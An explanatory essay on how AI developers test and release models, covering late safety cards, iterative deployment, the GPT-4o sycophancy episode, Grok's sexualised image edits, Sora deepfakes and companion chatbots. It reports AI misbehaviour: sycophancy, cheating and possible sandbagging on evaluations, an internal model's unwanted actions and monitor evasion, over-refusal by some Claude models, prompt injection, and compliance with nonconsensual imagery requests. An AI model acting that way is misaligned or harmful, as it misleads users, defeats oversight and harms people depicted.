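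In 2023, Google promised at the White House to publish reports for major releases, including the results of safety evaluations. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a similar promise it made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models. But the institute did not have access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release.

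The dispute was partly over what counts as a release. Google called the March version a "preview" and said a detailed technical report would come with the final one. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the letter's signers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. That seems the better rule for safety, since a preview can do the same harm as a final version with the same abilities and users.

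OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI had a reasonable argument for doing less testing, but a short report explaining which earlier results applied would have taken little work.

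xAI also released Grok 4 without a card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release. It was the company's first, according to ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

A late card doesn't prove that the testing was late. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that many people there worked on safety but most of this work went unpublished, The Vanguard USA reported. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy & Technology, went further than the evidence allows when he told Fortune that companies which miss these commitments "are clearly releasing models too quickly". The companies may have had other reasons for not publishing. Still, outsiders can't check a company's reasoning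 without a report, and they need the report most in the first weeks after release, when millions of people are trying the model and nobody outside the company knows its weak points.

The practice has improved since 2025, mainly for flagship models. Google published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it released the model in February 2026. xAI also wrote cards for later models, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, when that model was new. But xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, seven weeks after the release date Epoch AI gives for the model. That could be the date of a revision, though.

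California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report for each frontier model they release. An analysis from the California Assembly described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that doesn't prescribe any particular standard for safety plans. A developer can therefore comply whether it tested a model for a week or for six months.

When developers publish system cards on time, outsiders can check them. OpenAI published one with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and The Midas Project, a watchdog group, used the company's documents to argue that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own rules required. OpenAI denied this and said the rules applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods, according to Fortune (2026).

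The remaining gaps are mostly in variants and upgraded modes. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card that didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version that scored higher than its main rivals on several tests. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) found no public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro and noted that GPT-5.2 Pro had none either. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, but considered the omission a bad precedent.

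Some public summaries of training data are also missing, although the EU's AI Act requires one for each general-purpose model. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that 20 models had no summary when enforcement began in August. This suggests that legal duties alone don't get documents published on time, though a training-data summary is a different document from a system card.

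### Faster, smaller and earlier tests

Developers and evaluators have several answers to the criticism that testing is too short. The main one is automation, which works well for some purposes. A company with enough computing power can do 30,000 runs in a few days, as in the example above, and use another AI model to read the results. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

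But the easiest tests to automate also go out of date quickly. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. When models reach the top of a benchmark, a high score no longer shows whether they are dangerous, so testers need methods that can still distinguish between models. One is red teaming, in which experts investigate a model's limits by hand, but it is slower and more expensive, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

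New automated tests can also be expensive, and more computing power doesn't always help. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said that buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

It also seems reasonable to test small updates less, since most of the old results should still apply when a new model is almost the same as the last one. If a developer releases a flagship every ten weeks, repeating every test each time would waste effort that could go into harder questions.

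It is hard to know which updates are small. One commenter on Mahajan's post suggested that OpenAI's Pro models are the ordinary models with extra software that produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best. On this view, testing the underlying model is enough. Mahajan and the co-author agreed that Pro probably works this way, but replied that the complete system can be more capable than the model alone. OpenAI had treated this as a real possibility with GPT-5, when it ran biology tests on the Pro version because the ordinary one was already near the "High" threshold. Testing the complete system in such cases seems sensible, since a small gain matters more when a model is close to a threshold.

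Google relied on a similar argument in February 2026, when it upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google first said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, who wrote the report and writes for The Midas Project, inferred that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", and a jump of more than 50 points very likely counts as one.

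Capability scores also miss some important changes. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users changed the model's manner far more than its abilities.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, has a more basic objection to testing just before launch. He argued on X that public release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal testing. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which supports his argument. On this view, outside evaluators should start testing while the model is still in training, as Apollo is starting to do at OpenAI.

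Testing during training would also reduce the time pressure before launch, because engineers would learn about problems while they could still change the training. It can't replace the final tests, since a model may develop new behaviors in its last weeks of training. Developers would also have to show outsiders unfinished models and explain how they train them. Chan supported earlier testing but told Axios that it wouldn't solve the underlying difficulty of containing something much smarter than the people who designed its containment.

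### What drug approvals show about deadlines

Accounts from AI testers show that some feel rushed, but not that the models they had less time with turned out less safe. Medicine has better evidence on a similar question, because American law sets deadlines for reviewing new drugs and regulators record what happens to those drugs afterwards.

Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and in return aims to decide on most applications by a set date. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that approvals then bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black-box" warning, the most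 serious kind on a drug's label.

These figures are very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data fit anything from a slight increase to a very large one. FDA staff disputed the data in the same journal and reported no statistically significant difference after making corrections. A 2012 analysis by Carpenter and different co-authors again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

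The pattern may also arise because reviewers take longest over the drugs that worry them most, so risky drugs would cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly addresses this by examining dates that have little to do with any particular drug. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that agencies had rushed most. Agencies might still save doubtful cases for the end of the year, but the result is harder to explain without some effect of haste.

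A comparable study of AI would need a source of time pressure that doesn't depend on how risky the model is. A rival's launch might provide one, as when OpenAI hurried GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers could compare models that a company rushed out after a rival's launch with the company's other models, counting the serious faults found in each within six months of its release. They would need to know how long each model spent in testing, which companies rarely publish, and have far more releases to study than the six flagships OpenAI has produced in the past year.

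## Learning from early release

Testers can't anticipate everything that millions of people will do with a model, no matter how long they test it. OpenAI addresses this through iterative deployment, in which it releases successive models early, watches how people use them, and applies what it learns to the next one.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" with very powerful AI. If a company releases weaker systems first, it can make its mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. People and governments also get time to see what the technology does, adjust the economy and write rules.

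The argument for learning from early release assumes that AI improves gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. If that were right, developers would learn little about dangerous models from current ones, and it would make sense to treat each model with more caution than its abilities seemed to require. OpenAI now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

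OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3 gives the argument some support. The company opened the model to outside developers in June 2020, starting with a small group. It had paid particular attention to the risk of political influence operations, but found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. This is the company's own account, but it's a plausible example of real use correcting a developer's guesses.

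In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out, and said the company's early worry about releasing GPT-2's weights was "misplaced". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had already disputed the company's claim that it was too cautious with GPT-2. According to The Decoder, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was itself iterative deployment. If he is right, iterative deployment can include waiting months between steps.

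Lessons from one model also help less if the next is very different. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argued that precautions can stop working after an important change between models, and that a company that waits for visible harm will respond too late. OpenAI partly agrees, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

Iterative deployment is a reason to keep the release gap small, but not to train models faster. Faster training makes each release a bigger jump in capability, or leaves people less time to adapt between releases. Iterative deployment also suits OpenAI commercially. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company needed feedback from real work to develop its technology further.

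### From a user's report to a better model

The feedback loop starts when a user complains or the company's monitoring detects something odd. Staff check whether the problem is part of a pattern, then limit the damage by changing the model's prompt, restricting access or going back to an older version. Once they understand the cause, they retrain the model and add a test for the failure, so later versions are less likely to repeat it unnoticed.

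A company can learn from early use without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that could stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. OpenAI said the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, but the episode supports cautious internal use at least as much as early public release.

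The number of users affects both how quickly a company learns and how much harm it does while learning. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000 each day, one in 50 of those people reports it immediately, and the company takes five days after the first report to withdraw the model. On average, the fault harms about 50 people before anyone reports it, whatever the number of users. The rest depends on the size of the release:

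| Users | Average wait for the first report | People harmed in the next five days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 days | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 5 days | 50 |
| 100 million | just over an hour | 5,000 |

A company may learn nothing about a rare fault from a very small release, but a very large one can harm thousands of people after the company knows about the fault. This is a good reason to widen access in steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, which reportedly went to about 20 organisations first, according to IBM's *GPT-5.6 launches, but OpenAI is taking it slow*.

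Learning from early release works only if people can notice the harm and connect it to the model. The harm also has to be limited, so that the damage done before the fix is tolerable, and reversible, so that withdrawing the model helps. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help would fail the last two conditions even if OpenAI switched the model off within minutes.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company prepares in advance for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". These risks include those from biological and chemical weapons, so OpenAI doesn't propose to learn about the worst dangers by trial and error. But harms that build up slowly or are hard to measure can fall outside these criteria, which leaves OpenAI to rely more on what it learns from releasing its models.

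As models become more capable, more of their possible harms do not meet the conditions for learning from early release. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. By November 2026, it was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and acknowledged that this slowed its releases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

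The best-known test of iterative deployment concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek people's approval by flattering them or agreeing with things that aren't true. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's reinforcement learning already rewarded answers for being correct, safe and helpful, among other things. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

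The test results were mostly reassuring. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare versions on a small share of real users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

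OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model before launch, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI said its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed the experts' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

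The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising everything. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours and ended roughly five days after the rollout began.

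OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its general release.

Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that OpenAI's formal tests missed a fault that users exposed within days. The company could then quickly withdraw the update and publish an explanation for other developers to learn from. Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the fuller account that followed to a good report on a service outage.

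Critics can reply that OpenAI didn't need hundreds of millions of users to discover the problem. Its own experts had noticed something wrong, a researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

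The critics have the better case on the decision to launch, but neither account shows that a longer schedule would have changed that decision. OpenAI already had the warning and gave it too little weight. The episode also shows that user feedback can mislead a company. Thumbs-up ratings helped cause the problem, A/B tests then made the result look good, and public complaints led to the correction.

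### Safety scores across 72 models

If developers learn from each release, later models should be safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and a model's violation rate was the share of its responses that did.

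The average violation rate was 54.4%, but newer models generally did better. The Spearman correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.612, where −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower violation rate than every older one, and 0 would mean no overall trend. The correlation was weaker among closed models alone (−0.403) and open-weight models alone (−0.463). Violation rates fell consistently in the Claude and GPT families, but the pattern was weaker or uneven in others, including Gemini and Qwen.

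A model could get a low violation rate by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto also gave the models harmless versions of the same instructions. Across all 72 models, violations had no significant link to unnecessary refusals. But among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless requests, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them. Some of the improvement in that family may therefore come from general caution.

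The study doesn't show that releasing models more often makes them safer, because it measured when each model came out, not how often its developer released one. Suppose one company releases a model every two months and another once a year, and both cut their violation rates by ten percentage points a year. Both would show a strong downward trend even if release pace had no effect. Training methods improved across the industry over these years, and larger open-weight models also had lower violation rates.

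Violation rates fell roughly in parallel for open-weight and closed models, even though developers of open-weight models see less of how people use them. This doesn't fit well with the idea that user feedback drove the trend. A better test would compare how much each developer improved per year with how often it released models, controlling for model size and spending on safety research. It would also need to cover more than this one simulated task, which used a single AI judge and no jailbreak attempts.

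### Open weights, slow harms and consent

Faults found after release are harder to correct in open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw a faulty version as OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, took the opposite view, telling IBM that if developers put everything out in the open, everybody will find the real problems and developers can then fix them. This works for faults that users want fixed, but someone who wants a model for a harmful purpose can keep the old version. Even well-meaning users such as hospitals may have little choice but to use open-weight models. Nakao and Takemoto note that privacy rules often push hospitals towards running these models locally, and in their tests open-weight models had a median violation rate of 72.8%, compared with 23.7% for closed models.

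Slow harms are harder to notice than a chatbot's excessive praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises, a question also disputed in lawsuits against OpenAI. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no good way to tell how common such crises were. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In tests around 2020, Krueger had found that the company's technology sometimes gave disturbing answers about suicide and eating disorders.

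Supporters of early release can reply that a longer wait before launch might not have revealed these harms either, since some develop over months of use. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

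So the feedback loop can correct harms that develop slowly, but in this case it took months and depended on OpenAI looking for them. Commercial pressure can also work against these corrections. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Critics also object that users never agreed to be test subjects. Altman said in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks*. He excluded catastrophic risks and loss of control, as Sunil (2026) noted in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*. Joshua Topolsky, co-founder of the news site The Verge, still said no one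 should accept this trade-off (Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026)).

The GPT-4o update changed a product people already relied on, and OpenAI later admitted that its release notes said too little. That makes it a weak defence of the update to say that people choose to use ChatGPT and can stop. Asking volunteers to try new versions first, as OpenAI promised afterwards, is a better approach for users, but it doesn't help people who never use the model, such as the target of a scam written with it.

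OpenAI has argued more broadly that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in its development, and that people join the debate more effectively once they have used the technology themselves. That may be true, but people who get a say only after release have no chance to refuse the release itself.

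## What wider capabilities do to safety

When a developer gives a model a new medium or tool, or opens it to a new group of users, people can misuse the model in new ways, and the developer's existing tests may not catch them. For example, someone could ask an image editor to undress a stranger in a photograph, which a text-only chatbot can't do. To learn whether the editor will comply, testers have to give it photographs of real people and make the same request.

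Existing safeguards can also stop working. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that the social network X, which Elon Musk's xAI owned at the time, typically found child sexual abuse material by matching it against a database of known illegal images. This method misses newly generated AI images because they aren't in the database.

Some hazards exist only when a model has several abilities at once. For example, a web page may contain hidden instructions to forward the user's private emails to a thief. A model that can read web pages, see the user's inbox and send emails may follow those instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The page would do little harm if the model couldn't send anything, and the model wouldn't come across the instructions if it never read web pages. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calls the combination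 of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta".

A model with n abilities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of abilities, so five abilities make 10 pairs and ten make 45. Most pairs are harmless, but testers have to work out which ones aren't. They also have to check larger combinations, since the email theft needs three abilities.

Combining media can also give a model unexpected capabilities. In February 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suspended a feature of its video model Seedance 2.0 that could generate a person's voice from a photo of their face. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reported that the company also stopped accepting realistic photos and videos of people as references and added a live check in which users record their own face and voice. When ByteDance was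 preparing the model's international release in March, it blocked video generation from any material with real faces, according to The Next Web (2026).

After a scandal, it is easy to blame a new capability for what weak safeguards allowed. A simple formula helps to separate them:

harmful outputs = harmful requests × share of those requests that the model fulfils

Wider capabilities and more users mostly increase the number of harmful requests, while safeguards reduce the share that the model fulfils. If two developers offer the same capability but their models respond very differently to the same requests, different safeguards are the likely reason.

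### Image editing in Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok could undress people in photos long before the scandal of early 2026. In May 2025 an investigative report showed that it answered requests like "remove her clothes" on X and posted the results publicly. Grok then began to refuse, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*. The refusals can't have been very reliable, because someone who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok complied with about 90% of such requests.

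At the end of December, X added an "edit image" option that let users alter any photo on the site. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

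Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked some by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%, or about three million. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted swimwear as revealing. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of its own sample of more than 20,000 images.

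The Center also estimated that Grok made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, by scaling up from 101 found in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could add further error. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) calls all of these images child sexual abuse material. The Center's category was wider, so some may not meet the legal definition, but it would be a very serious failure even if only a small fraction did.

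X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. The following week, it said nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Lawfare noted that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

Nine Reuters reporters then ran a test that helps separate the effect of image editing from that of xAI's safeguards. They gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another, asked it to put the people in sexualised or humiliating poses, and said the subjects hadn't consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, a drop that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all identical or nearly identical requests.

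So safeguards explain most of the difference between Grok and its rivals, but they don't reduce the risk to zero. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that people had used Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures, and that Reddit users were swapping prompts that worked (summarised in Mwende (2025), *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*). The Reddit users were looking for ways around the rules, whereas the Reuters reporters made blunt requests. Even for blunt requests, no successes in 55 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5%. A 5% rate would produce 100,000 images from two million requests.

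Narrow tools also produce sexualised images of people without their consent. Ten websites built for "nudifying" photos drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Grok combined easy editing with public posting to a huge audience. Conger and colleagues estimate that it was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

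Merging the two products also made it harder to deal with warnings. Safety staff at X repeatedly told management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, but struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under EU law assessed Grok.

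Vergnolle argues that xAI removed guardrails or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". Former employees' accounts support the claims about edginess and growth better than the one about speed. They said that new rules allowed staff to train Grok on sexual material and that Musk pushed to increase the time people spent with it. Daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% between 1 and 19 January compared with the same days in December, so xAI had little commercial reason to act quickly.

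The problem continued after the first restrictions. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. In October, Ofcom, the British media regulator, said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in early December.

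People can also try to protect their photos by adding faint noise that makes later edits fail. *BODYBENCH* (2026) reports that researchers had tested this defence on other kinds of editing but not on nudification. It introduced a test for nudification and found that success on the usual editing tasks does not guarantee protection against real abuse.

### Realistic video and impersonation

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 as a phone app on 30 September 2025, and people downloaded it a million times in five days. Realistic generated video can show a real person doing something they never did, so OpenAI asked people to opt in by recording a "cameo" before others could use their likeness.

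Researchers at Columbia Journalism School's Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all of them, Meta refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). Sora refused these simple requests unless the person had a cameo. OpenAI said it was stricter with Sora than with ChatGPT because very realistic video and audio raise greater concerns about deception. Within a day of Sora's launch, however, a detection company had used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes on it.

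The rules on faces also did not prevent other kinds of deception. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims from recent news, leaving out claims about named officials. Sora made 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt, including one of an election official in Moldova destroying ballots. A free tool removed Sora's watermark in about four minutes. The watermark may not matter much, since three Sora videos that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views with it still on.

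Rubinson and Chomnalez didn't test the same claims on other video generators, so we can't tell from their result whether Sora's safeguards were worse than its rivals'. The result does show what video adds to text, since a text model could have written the claim about the ballots but couldn't have produced the footage.

OpenAI fixed some gaps quickly. On 10 October a request for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a figure resembling President Zelensky, but the same request failed five days later. But OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, as AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported.

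*VMDT* (2025) compared the safety of five video models. The four open-source models had no refusals or filters, so every harmful prompt got through. Luma, the only closed model, was the safest overall, though none of the five was robust. When harmful requests were worded in a more complex way, the models often failed to make the intended video, probably because they weren't capable enough. If so, more capable models would make those videos unless developers added safeguards.

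In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, and it also dropped plans for video generation inside ChatGPT (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). This narrowed OpenAI's range of capabilities, but Disney, its partner on Sora, described the decision as a shift in priorities. The decision isn't evidence that OpenAI found the hazards unmanageable.

### Companion chat with minors

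Former Google engineers founded Character.AI, which lets people create and talk to chatbots that play celebrities or fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the lawsuit, he believed he was in love with one of the chatbots, and the company neither alerted a parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Families in several states brought similar cases, and in early 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several of them.

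Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots led children into self-harm. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company had already decided in October 2025 to end open-ended chat for under-18s. It filed for bankruptcy a year later with more than 20 million monthly users, according to Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

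Character.AI's product was narrower than ChatGPT because it offered entertainment and companionship rather than help with every kind of work. Its hazards came from vulnerable users and long, emotional conversations. A developer can therefore add a serious risk by opening a fairly simple product to teenagers, without making the underlying model more capable.

xAI gave its companions instructions that made these hazards worse. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained the ones for Ani, an anime-style character that xAI launched in 2025. They told the chatbot to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Instructions for other companions included ways to revive a conversation that was dying down. In October 2026 Ofcom said the company had barred companions such as Ani from sexually explicit conversations as part of new restrictions on Grok in Britain, according to CNA's *UK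 media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

Developers of general assistants face similar accusations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI hadn't instructed ChatGPT to act jealous, but it was running on GPT-4o, a sycophantic model. OpenAI's later switch to GPT-5 suggests that a developer can reduce sycophancy without removing the ability to chat.

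The evidence on AI companions is much weaker than the evidence on image editing. Settlements don't establish whether a chatbot caused a death, and the number of lawsuits against a company depends on how many teenagers use its products and for how long. A fairer comparison would give every product the same conversations, written to resemble a troubled 14-year-old's and spread over several weeks, and measure how often each product encouraged dependence or failed to direct the user to help.

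### Deliberately narrow strategies

Some researchers and companies want to avoid the hazards of broad capabilities by building or selling more limited systems. They don't all limit the same thing, and a system with little autonomy can still have very broad knowledge.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped pioneer modern neural networks, wants AI systems to have less autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of its answers. Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm. Software would block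 the action if that probability was too high.

Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so Scientist AI would need broad knowledge to serve as one. Someone could turn it into an agent by writing a program that keeps asking it what to do next and carries out the answers. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't test a working system, so it doesn't show whether developers can remove an AI's goals without losing much of its usefulness.

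*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), by Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman, argues for very capable systems that work on particular problems within set limits. Its best-developed example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors working without their usual references or colleagues solved about 20%. But the system got its best result when it ran on OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model. Microsoft measured how well a narrow product could diagnose patients, but didn't measure whether narrowness made it easier to control. Suleyman's plan also includes an AI companion for everyone, which would be hard to keep narrow.

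Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, planned to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. A company with no customers has no launch deadlines and no users trying to get around its safeguards. It also can't learn from ordinary use, and outsiders have no safety outcomes to judge it by until it releases something. The plan delays products but doesn't limit what the final system can do. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even going straight to superintelligence would involve releasing the system gradually.

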